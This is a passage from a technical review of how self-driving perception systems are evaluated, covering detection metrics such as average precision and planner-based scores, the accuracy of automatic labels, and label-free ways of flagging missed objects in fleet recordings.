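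Centre distance also works badly for long vehicles. Hoss describes a system that detects only the rear of a truck. If the truck is 12 m long and the system's box covers the last 4 m, the centres are 4 m apart and the overlap is 33%. Both measures would usually count this as a miss and a ghost, even though the system has correctly located the rear of the truck, which matters most to a car behind it.

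*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) proposes comparing box corners instead of centres. If the predicted box for a 12 m trailer has a heading 10° off, its centre error can be zero while its corners are about a metre out of place, perhaps in the next lane.

When objects stand close together, one report may lie within the limit of several labels. The usual solution is to pair reports and labels one to one so that the total distance is smallest, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently. If the system reports one pedestrian twice, the extra report counts as a ghost. If it reports two cyclists riding side by side as one, the program counts a miss, unless the rules let a single report match both.

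The two lists also have to refer to the same moment, so programs interpolate the labels to the times of the system's frames. The team must then decide how late the system can start reporting an object without being counted as an error. A tolerance of a few frames removes trivial differences at the edge of a track, but a much longer one would hide dangerously late detections.

### Spurious labels and shared misses

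Even rare annotation mistakes can outnumber the failures that the developers want to find. In a set of 1,000,000 objects, let the system miss 100 that the annotators have marked. The annotators are careful, but they have also made 1,000 spurious labels, such as a box around a reflection in a shop window. The system correctly reports nothing there, so the program lists 1,100 apparent misses. The share that is real is

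100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9%.

The share of real misses on the list falls as the system improves. With only 10 real misses and the same 1,000 spurious labels, about 1% of the list would be real.

Adjudication makes the list usable. If an adjudicator judges 95% of the cases correctly, 95 real misses and 50 spurious ones remain, so 66% of the list is real. Requiring a second adjudicator with the same accuracy to agree would leave about 90 real misses and 2 or 3 spurious ones, but about 10 real misses would be lost because at least one of the two dismissed them. This calculation assumes that the two make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic for a reflection that looks like a person. Hiding which list a box came from helps keep adjudicators from favouring the system or their colleagues.

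Adjudication covers only the cases in which the lists differ:

| | System reports the object | System does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator marks it | Match | Apparent miss |
| Annotator does not mark it | Apparent ghost | No record |

The bottom right cell contains the real objects that the system and the annotator both missed. If there are 40 of them in the example, the system has 140 misses, and the comparison can reveal at most 100. Adjudication cannot recover the other 40 because it only reviews disagreements.

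The annotator and the system make correlated errors, as two versions of the software do. A person in a dark coat against a dark van is hard for both to see, and a distant pedestrian who returns two lidar points gives both little information. Finding the objects that both miss requires another source, such as another annotator or software that looks for missing labels.

Apparent ghosts also need checking. Some are real people whom the system detected and the annotator overlooked, and these cases show what kinds of object annotators tend to miss.

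### Why average precision hides rare failures

Researchers usually condense matches, misses and ghosts into one number, average precision. A detector attaches a confidence to each object it reports, and developers choose how much confidence to require. Raising this threshold leaves fewer ghosts but more misses. At every threshold, a program calculates the share of reported objects that are real and the share of real objects that the detector found. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots the first share against the second. Mean average precision is the average of this number over the object classes.

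Average precision is useful for comparing detectors, but it gives little weight to rare objects. For example, a test set might contain 100,000 vehicles, 50 of them overturned lorries. The old version of a detector finds 90,000 vehicles, including all 50 overturned lorries. The new version finds 200 more distant parked cars but misses every overturned lorry. The share of vehicles detected rises from 90.00% to 90.15%, and average precision will probably rise too. A separate score for overturned lorries would expose the problem, but only if someone had created that class before annotation began.

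Average precision also ignores where an error occurs. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) gives the example of a detector that always reports a nonexistent object directly in front of the car. It scores about the same as one that always reports a nonexistent object 30 m behind the car.

Half of the nuScenes Detection Score is mean average precision, and the other half measures errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes. These errors are measured only for objects that the detector found, so missing a parked car affects the score in the same way as missing a car braking just ahead. When Philion and colleagues removed five vehicles per scene from otherwise perfect detections, the score hardly depended on whether the missing vehicles were near or far, fast or slow.

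### Scoring by the driving decision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose judging perception by how much it harms the choice of action. Let s be the true state of the road, x the raw sensor and map data, and ŝ(x) the description that the perception system produces from x. The planner assigns a value Q(s, a) to each action a and chooses the action with the highest value, π(s). Given the perception system's description, it chooses π(ŝ(x)) instead. The perception system is probably approximately correct if

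P[Q(s, π(ŝ(x))) ≥ Q(s, π(s)) − ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

Judged in the true situation, the chosen action should therefore be at most ε worse than the best one, and the system may exceed this limit with a probability of at most δ. Developers can set several pairs of ε and δ to allow mild errors more often than serious ones. To test the condition, they need the true state s, which in practice comes from annotation and so includes the annotators' mistakes.

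Their main example shows why a small measurement error can break the limit. A car travels at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead. If the vehicle is in the same lane and there is no room to change lanes, the car has to brake at

30² / (2 × 150) = 3 m/s².

Strong braking is unnecessary if the vehicle is at the side of the road rather than in the lane. These two positions are 5 m apart, which is less than 3.5% of the 150 m distance to the vehicle. A score based on relative distance would therefore count the measurement as accurate, even though the error changes whether the car should brake hard.

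They therefore measure sideways position in lane widths and keep the percentage error for distance along the lane. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a 5 m sideways error is 1.4 lane widths, while a 5 m error along the lane is still about 3%.

These units give a tolerance for measurement errors. Suppose an error of size d changes the value of any action by at most L × d. According to the paper's lemma, keeping d below ε/L is enough to meet the definition. But the loss can then reach 2ε, because the error may both lower the value of the best action by ε and raise the value of a worse one by ε, so the tolerance should be ε/(2L).

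The definition is less useful for detecting misses, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues count misses and ghosts of relevant objects under the allowance δ. A system that overlooked every overturned lorry could still pass if such lorries were rare enough. They apply the definition to ride comfort and treat safety separately. A safety-critical miss occurs when the system takes a dangerous situation for a harmless one, and a safety-critical ghost is the reverse.

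The definition is also stricter than necessary, as they acknowledge. It judges each frame by itself, but a single-frame lapse usually makes no noticeable difference to the ride.

### Scoring with a trained planner

The value function Q belongs to one company's planner. Philion and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that anyone can run, and trained it on 1.2 million trajectories of annotated cars in nuScenes. The network receives the map and the objects from the previous two seconds. It estimates the probability that the car will be in each 30 cm square of its surroundings, for each quarter of a second over the next four seconds.

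The network runs once with the annotated objects and once with the detector's objects. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far apart the two forecasts are and is 0 for a perfect detector. It is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all squares and time steps, where p is the probability of a square with the annotated objects and q is its probability with the detector's objects.

Two outcomes are enough to show how this works. With the annotated objects, the network gives the car a 90% chance of driving on and a 10% chance of stopping. A ghost on the pavement changes these to 88% and 12%, and the divergence is 0.002. A ghost in the lane changes them to 10% and 90%:

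0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76.

MEGVII, a leading detector at the time, had its worst result in the recordings because of a false detection directly ahead that made a truck appear to be reversing. PKL, unlike the nuScenes score, rose when the missing vehicles were close or fast.

The team also asked online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. In 730 answers about 75 scenes, 79% matched PKL and 21% matched the nuScenes score. The researchers had added the errors artificially and selected scenes in which the two scores ranked them differently, so the 79% is not a measure of how often PKL is right in general. Some comments also suggested that workers had misunderstood the task.

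The square to which the network gave the highest probability was correct in only 19% of cases, and was on average 1.27 m from the car's true position. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) adds that the network is not given the route, so at a junction it cannot tell whether the car should turn left or right. The same analysis found that PKL and mean average precision agree on which detectors are better overall but differ in dense traffic, at junctions, at high speed, in rain and at night. For the MEGVII detector, PKL was 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 in the slowest range of moving speeds, while mean average precision was almost the same (0.49 and 0.51).

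Developers can lose this detail again by averaging. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) describes the usual practice of reporting the mean and median PKL over all samples. The median would not change if one sample in a thousand were catastrophic. Ranking the clips by PKL and watching the worst ones is a better way to find failures.

PKL would probably rank the woman at the kerb low on that list. Drivers in the training data mostly drive on past waiting people, so the network forecasts much the same path with and without her. Comparing the software with the driver's actions fails for the same reason. To catch this miss, a score has to account for what she might do next.

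### Braking and steering effort

Kaul and colleagues do not use a planner. They calculate how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of each error. For a missed object moving at constant speed, the braking required is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t)),

where Δv is the closing speed, R the distance and t a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a stationary car 40 m ahead requires 2.7 m/s². At 10 m the formula gives 16.5 m/s², which is more than any ordinary car can achieve, so they cap the result at 10. The score for a miss is the highest value during the time that the system overlooks the object.

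Ghosts need a different score because a weak but persistent ghost can disrupt a drive more than a brief one. The score is the average braking multiplied by the duration. One ghost in nuScenes lasted 19 seconds and never required more than 1.6 m/s² of braking, but its score was 7.2 m/s, or about 26 km/h of lost speed.

They scored three detection systems on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public dataset, and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. The errors above the thresholds still need review. Before scoring an object, their program checks whether the object could physically reach the self-driving car within five seconds, but the program has no information about lanes. About 90% of the missed cars that it rated critical in nuScenes were off the self-driving car's path, with median sideways distances of more than 20 m. A stricter check, which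 projects each vehicle's current motion forward and looks for a collision, kept only 2% of the misses, but it could overlook a pedestrian who is about to change direction.

Considering steering effort as well as braking removes some of the false alarms. One system overlooked a car in its own lane for 38 frames, which gave the maximum braking score of 10 m/s², though a gentle lane change at 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the car. This assumes the next lane was free, which the formula does not check. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to select clips for review and advise against using them to certify that a system is safe.

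Other recent scores combine similar factors. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) bases its danger zones on the safe distances that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defined, and includes the time the system needs to detect an object. In its results for objects seen from above, a method with a precision of 0.50 had a safety score of 0.47, while one with a precision of 0.43 scored only 0.19. *EPSM* (2025) scores objects and lane markings together, since an error in one can change how dangerous an error in the other is. On DeepAccident, a dataset of accident scenes, it identified critical errors that conventional scores missed.

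### Whether these scores predict driving

In the main experiment on the question, average precision predicted driving performance better than scores based on planning. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, put 16 lidar detectors into the same driving system and tested each on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. They then calculated each score's correlation with the number of collisions, where 1 is perfect. The nuScenes score reached 0.91 and average precision 0.90. The better of two planner-based scores, which measured how far detection errors moved the planned path, reached 0.77. Average precision weighted towards nearby objects did best, at 0.96.

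These results are a good reason not to choose a detector by a planner-based score alone, but they are weaker evidence about how to find rare failures. The experiment ranked whole detectors, half of them versions saved midway through training, and a detector that is worse at everything will also crash more. A correlation over 16 detectors cannot show whether a score picks out the one dangerous miss among thousands of harmless ones. Schreier and colleagues also used only one planner and did not test PKL itself.

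Developers can use several offline scores because they are quick to calculate. In this experiment, calculating them took about four minutes, while driving the routes with one detector took three days.

### How accurate automatic labels are

All of these scores depend on the labels. Waymo tested whether an offboard model could supply them. Its system detects objects in the lidar frames, links the detections into tracks, then uses all the points in a track to refine the box in each frame. Refining with the whole track instead of a single frame raised the share of moving-vehicle boxes that met the strict 80% overlap threshold from 58% to 66%.

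To compare the model with people, Waymo's researchers picked five recordings at random and asked three experienced annotators to label them again independently. They scored both the new human labels and the automatic ones against the labels already published with the dataset. The results for vehicles, in average precision, were:

| Comparison | Human annotators (mean) | Offboard model |
|---|---|---|
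| 3D boxes, 70% overlap | 86.5 | 85.4 |
| 3D boxes, 80% overlap | 60.5 | 56.9 |
| Boxes seen from above, 70% overlap | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| Boxes seen from above, 80% overlap | 86.3 | 87.6 |

The human score fell from 86.5 to 60.5 at the stricter overlap limit because many boxes did not line up closely enough, not because annotators missed more vehicles. They labelled the same vehicles at both limits. Much of the disagreement was about height, which is why the scores are so much higher when the boxes are compared from above. People also made the published labels, which contain errors of their own.

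*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) measured position errors in metres on the same five recordings, counting only boxes that contained at least one lidar point. The offboard and human labels had similar errors, and an onboard detector had much larger ones.

Two years later, *DetZero* (2023) reported an offboard model that outperformed the average human annotator on these recordings. According to the paper, however, the annotators relabelled single frames, while the published labels drew on many. If so, the annotators had less information than the model, and the result does not show that the model would beat an annotator who can play the clip back and forth.

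The five recordings total 100 seconds of driving, which is enough to show that offboard models place boxes around ordinary vehicles about as well as people do. But they contain too few unusual objects to show how often the models or people would miss one. Elsewhere in the data, Waymo's researchers noticed that the model missed sitting pedestrians and heavily hidden objects, and mistook similarly shaped objects for cars.

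Automatic labels are good enough for much of the training. An onboard detector reached an average precision of 71.2 for vehicles when humans labeled all the training recordings. It reached 64.3 with human labels for only a tenth of the recordings, and 70.0 when automatic labels were added for the rest.

Testing places higher demands on the labels. *DetZero* reports that its automatic labels included fewer pedestrians than the human ones, particularly far away, and that a detector trained on them made fewer false detections. If the same labels served as ground truth, a system would lose no points for missing those distant pedestrians and would be marked wrong for detecting them. Offboard labels are therefore safer for measuring the position and size of vehicles that both models have found than for establishing that a stretch of pavement is empty.

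## Flagging probable errors without labels

Annotators see only a small share of what a fleet records, so developers need a way to flag probable errors in unlabelled clips. Most methods compare two outputs that should agree. If the perception system reports a parked car in one frame, loses it in the next and reports it again in the third, at least one of those outputs is wrong. A program can detect this inconsistency without knowing where the car was.

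### How many flagged clips contain a failure

Any such method also flags some clips without failures. Its false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free clips that it flags. When failures are very rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct flags.

Suppose that 1 clip in 100,000 contains a failure, and that a trigger has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ten million clips then contain 100 failures. The trigger flags 90 of them, along with about 100,000 clips that contain none, so its precision is

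90 / (90 + 100,000) ≈ 0.09%,

or about one real failure in 1,100 flagged clips.

This is still about 90 times better than reviewing clips at random. At a minute per clip, a reviewer needs about 18.5 hours to find one failure among flagged clips, compared with nearly 1,700 hours among randomly chosen ones.

The factor of 90 is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, 0.90/0.01. If p is the share of clips with a failure, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, the precision is

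s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

which is close to p × s/f as long as real finds are much rarer than false alarms. Cutting false alarms therefore helps much more than catching the last few failures. Raising the sensitivity from 90% to 99% would raise the factor from 90 to 99, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 900. For half of the flagged clips to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 9 in a million.

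Developers can also require two triggers to flag the same clip. If two triggers like this one erred independently, both would flag 81% of failures and 0.01% of other clips, and one flagged clip in 13 would be a real failure. But false alarms often have a common cause. For example, a reflection in a shop window may set off both triggers. Such shared errors would make the precision much lower.

### Objects that vanish between frames

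In 2017, Ramanagopal and colleagues built what they believed to be the first complete system for finding a detector's errors in unlabelled driving data. One of its two checks uses a tracker to find cars the detector missed. A detector has to recognise a car in every image, and it may lose the car between two nearly identical frames. The tracker can often continue after the detector fails, because it only has to find the patch of pixels that looks most like the one it followed before. If no detection overlaps the tracked car by at least 50%, the system records a suspected miss.

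Tracking works forwards from an early detection, so it cannot find an object that the detector never reports, and neither can the comparison with later frames in shadow mode. Trackers also make mistakes, particularly in crowds where people's paths cross, and a track that has drifted off its object looks like a missed detection.

Perfect consistency can also be a symptom of a fault. If a camera freezes and keeps sending the same image, the detector reports the same objects in the same places, so comparing consecutive outputs reveals no error. *Fault Diagnosis for the Perception Software in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Hu, General Motors, 2020) therefore compares the images as well. A mean squared difference of zero between two consecutive images suggests that the feed has frozen.

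### Disagreement between stereo images

A stereo camera takes two images at the same moment from slightly different positions. An object's position shifts between the two images, and this shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearby objects. The disparity equals the focal length times the gap between the cameras, divided by the distance to the object. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 50 cm apart, a car 20 m away shifts by 17.5 pixels and a car 40 m away by about 9.

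The stereo check of Ramanagopal and colleagues calculates the disparity for each pixel. It then shifts every box from the right image by the median disparity inside the box and looks for a matching detection in the left image. If it finds none, it records a suspected miss.

The left and right images are so alike that a detector may well miss the same object in both. Hu lists these simultaneous failures as a gap in the method, along with objects that stay undetected for several frames. The check also produces false alarms, because a false detection in the right image looks like a miss in the left one, as does a car that a lamp post hides from only the left camera. Small objects also cause problems because their disparity is often wrong.

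### Results of the tracking and stereo checks

Many suspected misses were not real misses, so the team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the real ones. Its inputs were the position, size and confidence of the suspected miss, and the number, overlap and confidence of other detections and tracks around it. The tracking version also used the track's length.

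The researchers trained three car detectors, SSD, Faster R-CNN and RRC, on images from a video game. They then generated 104 new game sequences containing 80,655 stereo image pairs. They used 12 sequences to train the tracker and the classifiers, and tested on the other 92. The game supplied the true position of every car. They also ran the game-trained system on KITTI, a public dataset of real drives, and used its human labels only to score the results.

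The table shows the average precision of the suspected misses. The first number in each cell is the result of treating every suspected miss as real, and the second is the result with the classifier.

| Detector | Tracking, game | Tracking, KITTI | Stereo, game | Stereo, KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.44 → 0.77 | 0.65 → 0.87 | 0.47 → 0.77 | 0.59 → 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.50 → 0.85 | 0.71 → 0.92 | 0.50 → 0.81 | 0.54 → 0.82 |
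| RRC | 0.67 → 0.86 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.93 | 0.81 → 0.88 |

The 0.94 measures how well the classifier separated real misses from false alarms among the cases the two checks flagged. A missed car that neither check flagged does not lower the score, so the 0.94 does not mean that the system found 94% of missed cars.

Another of their experiments allows a rough estimate of the share of missed cars that the checks find. They added the suspected misses to each detector's output on KITTI and recalculated F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity. For RRC, F1 rose from 84.0% to 87.5%. If neither the original nor the expanded output contained ghosts, F1 would equal 2s/(1 + s), where s is the detector's sensitivity, and s would have risen from 72% to 78%. The checks would then have recovered about a fifth of the cars that RRC had missed. The same calculation gives 11% for SSD and 4%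 for Faster R-CNN. The real shares may be higher, because any ghosts among the added cars would have lowered F1.

The two checks mostly flagged different cars. For the RRC detector on the KITTI dataset, tracking flagged 1,335 suspected misses and stereo flagged 1,509, but only 493 were in both lists. Since the car records its position, developers can also map the suspected misses. In recordings from Oxford, several junctions had roughly twice as many suspected misses per frame as others that looked similar.

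All three detectors processed one image at a time. Newer detectors such as StreamPETR also use earlier frames, so they probably lose objects between frames less often. The misses that remain are then more likely to last for many frames, which makes them harder for a tracking check to find.

### Disagreement between camera and lidar

A camera and a lidar are less likely to fail for the same reason than two cameras are. Darkness, for example, affects a camera much more than a lidar, which supplies its own light. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how much the two sensors complement each other. They ran StreamPETR on the camera images and TransFusion-L on the lidar points of the nuScenes validation recordings, then checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each detector had found. Of these objects, 37.8% were found by both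 detectors, 22.4% only by the lidar detector, 8.6% only by the camera detector, and 31.2% by neither.

An object that both detectors miss causes no disagreement. The lidar detector missed 39.8% of the objects, and the camera detector found 8.6/39.8 of these, or 22%. Even a perfect comparison would therefore leave 78% of the lidar detector's misses undiscovered. The result depends strongly on distance, as the shares calculated from their figures show:

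| Distance | Objects both missed | Lidar misses that the camera found | Camera misses that the lidar found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 5.2% | 67% | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 19.7% | 36% | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 35.2% | 18% | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 58.3% | 6% | 24% |

Comparing the lidar detector with the camera works well close to the car, where there may be little time left to brake. In an emergency stop from 130 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 80 m, and at that distance the camera reveals few of the lidar detector's misses.

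These are research detectors. The team counted an object as missed if a detector's box overlapped it by 30% or less. The share of objects that both detectors missed fell when the team used stronger ones. The team did not study ghost objects or the effect of weather.

When the camera and lidar detectors disagree, the type of object helps show which is right. The camera detector alone found 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, because small objects return few lidar points. A reviewer therefore has more reason to believe a camera-only report of a cone than one of a truck. Cao and colleagues suggest trusting the camera for cones and pedestrians with fewer than five lidar points. Their support for this rule is modest, since the camera detector was the only one to succeed in just 54% to 67% of such cases.

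Hu proposes comparing a detector's output with a reference list of objects from other sensors, other vehicles or a central model of the surroundings. For each object in the reference, a program scores the detections by multiplying the overlap of the boxes by the similarity of the classes, which is 1 for two cars and 0.9 for a car and a truck, and keeps the highest score. Suppose the reference contains two cars, and the detector reports one of them as a truck with 80% overlap and misses the other. The cars score 0.72 and 0, so the average is 64% below a perfect score. Hu treats the reference as true and warns that an incorrect one leads to a wrong diagnosis. For instance, if another vehicle reports an object that isn't there, this car appears to have missed it.

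### Disagreement between several models

Developers can run several detectors on the same sensor data and look for objects that only some of them report. *KLDrive* (2026) compares detectors in this way to build a reliable description of a scene. It groups detections that have the same class and similar positions, sizes and headings, and records which detectors found each object. If an object appears before and after a frame but not in it, it interpolates the missing position.

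If four out of five detectors report a cyclist, the fifth has probably missed it. An object that only one detector reports is harder to judge. It may be a false detection, or the other four may have missed something unusual. Discarding it as an outlier would remove the kind of failure that developers are looking for.

An offboard model should be right more often than the onboard model when the two disagree, but it needs the raw sensor data, so it can only choose clips for people to annotate after the car has uploaded them. *RefAV* (2025), which describes a method for finding particular situations in driving logs, calls offboard perception prohibitively slow and leaves scaling beyond 1,000 logs to future work.

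The offboard model also misses some objects, such as the distant pedestrians absent from *DetZero*'s labels, and comparing the two models does not reveal an object that both miss.

### Changes that should leave the output unchanged

Developers can create a second view of a scene by altering a recording in a way that should not affect the result. They then run the software again and compare the outputs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes it as a solution when the correct output is hard to define. It also reports that Han and Zhou used metamorphic testing to separate genuine faults from false alarms in automatically generated driving scenarios.

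Stray lidar points away from the road should not make a car on the road disappear. In 2018, testers checked this on the lidar detector in Baidu's Apollo software. They took 1,000 recorded frames for each test and scattered extra points outside the area in which the software looks for obstacles. A frame normally contained more than 100,000 points. Adding 10 points reduced the number of reported objects in 2.7% of frames, adding 100 in 12.1%, and adding 1,000 in 33.5%. In one frame, 10 extra points made a pedestrian disappear. Baidu confirmed the fault.

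The testers compared only the number of objects, so they would not have noticed if a false detection had replaced a lost pedestrian. The method also cannot reveal an object that the detector misses both before and after the change. And the expected relation has to be true. For example, if the change makes an image so dark that nobody could see the pedestrian, losing the detection is not a fault.

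In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) turn the idea into a score for each image. They make nine copies of the image with small changes in properties such as brightness, blur and noise, then measure how well the detector's boxes overlap between copies. To test the score, they ran pairs of detectors on 1,000 KITTI images and checked whether the higher-scoring detector also matched the labels better. For one pair, it did in 95% of the images they kept.

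But they kept only 130 of the 1,000 images, because in the other 870 either the labels or the score showed too little difference between the two detectors. When they compared a detector after one round of training with a similar one after 50, the score correctly identified the better one in 73% of 217 images. A developer without labels could not select images this way, because the selection depends partly on how well each detector matches the labels.

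The score is also unsuitable for finding objects that the detector misses in every copy. It averages the overlap of boxes that match between copies, so an image can still get a high score if the detector finds a parked van in all nine copies but never finds the woman beside it.

Other recent methods use consistency to reduce annotation. Rivera, Stratil and Lienkamp (2025), in *Inconsistency-based Active Learning for LiDAR Object Detection*, mirrored lidar frames and used changes in the number of detected boxes to choose training data. With half the labelled data, this method matched the mean average precision of random selection. Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, estimate a detector's overall performance from the positions and confidence of the many overlapping boxes it proposes before it keeps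 the best ones. Their estimates are more accurate than those of earlier label-free methods. Neither result shows what share of individual misses the method would find, and objects for which the detector proposes no box do not contribute to Yoo and colleagues' estimate.

Altered inputs can also expose delays. In *ADPerf* (2025), Pham, Costa and colleagues made fewer than 670 changes to each lidar frame and tested the detection models in Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving system. Average detection time rose by up to 11.5 ms, and the percentage of dropped frames rose by 9%. A system that receives ten frames a second drops any frame that takes longer than 100 ms to process. Comparing finished object lists would not reveal these delays.

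### Tracks with unlikely sizes or speeds

A single track can look suspicious even if no other output contradicts it, for example if the object doubles in size between frames. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) introduces Fixy, a system that learns from existing labels which values are normal. Before Fixy, developers had to write rules by hand and decide how serious each violation was.

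A user of Fixy writes a few lines of code to calculate a feature, such as the volume of a box or the speed of an object between two frames. Fixy calculates the feature for all existing labels and estimates how common each value is using kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth curve over every observed value and adds the curves together. It treats each class separately, since a normal volume for a truck would be far too large for a pedestrian.

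To score a new track, Fixy averages the logarithms of its feature scores. In the paper's example, a detector reports a truck in two consecutive frames with volumes of 44.8 and 45.9 m³ and a speed of 2 m/s. If these values score 0.37, 0.39 and 0.21, the track's score is

(ln 0.37 + ln 0.39 + ln 0.21) / 3 ≈ −1.17.

Averaging makes short and long tracks comparable. The score has no meaning by itself and serves only to rank tracks against each other.

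To find objects that annotators missed, Fixy ranks the tracks that a detector reported but nobody labelled, with the most plausible first. The missing truck ranks high because its size and speed are normal. To find the detector's own errors, Fixy ranks the least plausible tracks first, and it needs no labels for the new recording to do this.

Kang and colleagues tested Fixy on 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft that a leading commercial vendor had labelled. They found missing labels in 32 scenes. In each of these, Fixy's top ten proposals included at least one of the missing objects. Across these scenes, 69% of the top-ten proposals were real labelling errors. A hand-written consistency rule achieved 32% with its results in random order and 39% with them sorted by the detector's confidence.

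The 69% excludes the 14 scenes in which no errors were found. If Fixy had made as many proposals per scene there, all of them false, its precision over all 46 scenes would have been about 48%.

Checking only the top ten also misses errors further down the list. The Lyft data contained too many errors to count, so the team measured sensitivity on one 15-second scene from an internal dataset. A full audit found 24 objects without labels, and Fixy had ranked 18 of them in the top ten for their class, a sensitivity of 75%. With so few objects, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 90%, even assuming the errors in the scene are independent.

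In a search of five Lyft scenes for detector errors, 82% of the top ten proposals were real errors, compared with 42% when the search picked detections close to the confidence threshold. The search excluded errors that simpler hand-written rules could find. The detector had assigned confidence as high as 95% to some of the remaining errors, so a search for uncertain detections would have missed them.

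In this mode, Fixy finds boxes with the wrong position or class, but it cannot rank an object for which the detector drew no box. It also scores unusual objects as likely errors. A lorry carrying a wind turbine blade, for example, needs a much larger box than most lorries. If the detector boxes it correctly, Fixy may list it as an error, and if annotators missed it, Fixy may put it near the bottom of the list of missing labels.

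Gaps in the existing labels add to this problem. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a study of six companies and four research institutes, identifies 18 recurring types of annotation error, including the omission of unusual cases. A distribution learned from such labels underestimates how likely these cases are.

### Signals inside the detector

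Recent monitors look for signs of a miss in the detector's internal activity, the intermediate values its neural network calculates. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) summarises this activity with five statistics per channel, including the mean, the maximum and the standard deviation. A second, small network uses the summaries from four consecutive frames to estimate the probability that the detector has missed something.

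For training, a frame counted as faulty if the detector had missed even one road user in a corridor 11 m wide and 50 m long ahead of the car. *LFA* (2026), which monitors camera detectors, uses a similar rule because average precision can stay high even when a detector misses an object.

The monitor was tested with the lidar detector CenterPoint on 6,019 nuScenes frames, 918 of which contained a miss. Given a random frame with a miss and a random frame without one, the monitor scored the frame with the miss higher 70.4% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and a version of the monitor that used only one frame achieved 68.6%. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, at 43.6%, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one detection often has high confidence.

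At a sensitivity of 95%, the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 76%. It would flag about 872 of the 918 frames with a miss, but also about 3,870 of the 5,101 frames without one. Only 18% of the flagged frames would contain a miss, compared with 15% of all frames. If misses were rare, a flagged frame would be about 1.25 times (0.95/0.76) as likely to contain one as a frame chosen at random. At a sensitivity of 50%, the false-alarm rate was 24%, and this factor would be about 2. Both factors are far below the 90 in the worked example. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor only alongside other evidence.

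### Why agreement is not evidence of correctness

Comparing two detectors reveals a miss only when one detector misses a pedestrian that the other detects. Suppose each detector misses 50 out of 1,000 pedestrians, a sensitivity of 95%. If they miss different people, they disagree about 100 pedestrians, and the comparison reveals every miss. If they miss the same 50, they agree about all 1,000 and the comparison reveals none, which makes this pair more dangerous.

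The same problem arises when a single detector processes altered copies of an image. In a simplified model by Manoharan and colleagues, a detector finds the only object in each copy with probability p, independently of the other copies. The probability that two copies give the same result is

p² + (1 − p)².

The probability that a detector gives the same result on both copies of an image is 0.82 whether it finds the object 90% or 10% of the time. A detector that never finds the object is consistent every time. The proof that better detectors score higher therefore assumes that p, the probability of finding the object, is above one half. In practice, the team gives a pair of copies a score of zero if the detector finds nothing in either. That helps when the image contains one object, but not when the detector misses one of several.

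Like shared recordings, shared annotation rules can cause detectors to make the same errors. If the rules excluded people sitting on the ground, every detector trained on those labels may have learned to ignore them. Training a new model on an older model's automatic labels can also make the two agree more often without making either more accurate. Even camera and lidar detectors miss many of the same objects. In the data of Cao and colleagues, 31% of objects were missed by both detectors, compared with the roughly 21% expected if their errors were independent.

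Agreement between two systems is stronger evidence that their outputs are correct if developers have checked, on annotated clips, that the systems rarely miss the same objects. Without that check, when both systems detect no one on a pavement, it may be empty or they may both have missed a woman there.

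## Searching fleet recordings for unusual scenes

Developers can also look for unusual clips and then check whether the perception system fails on them. A clip of a lorry carrying a boat is worth annotating even if every detector agrees about it, because none of their training data may have included one. Triggers based on disagreement would miss that clip. But searching for unusual scenes requires a measure of how rare a scene is, in a collection too large for anyone to watch.

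### Rare objects and difficult objects

A detector can be uncertain about an object because its training data contained few similar objects or because the lidar recorded too little of it. A flatbed trailer 15 m away may return thousands of lidar points but belong to a type that seldom appears in the training data. An ordinary car 70 m away behind a hedge may return three points, and more training can't recover the shape the lidar missed. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of object rare and the second hard. Statisticians make the same distinction, calling uncertainty epistemic if more data can reduce it and aleatoric otherwise.

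Measures of a model's uncertainty usually mix the two. A common one uses an ensemble, which is several copies of a detector trained from different random starting points. A program records the confidence s that each copy gives an object, counting a miss as zero, and calculates the variance. If three of five copies report an object with a confidence of 0.9 and the other two miss it, the mean is 0.54 and the variance is

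0.6 × (0.9 − 0.54)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.54)² ≈ 0.19.

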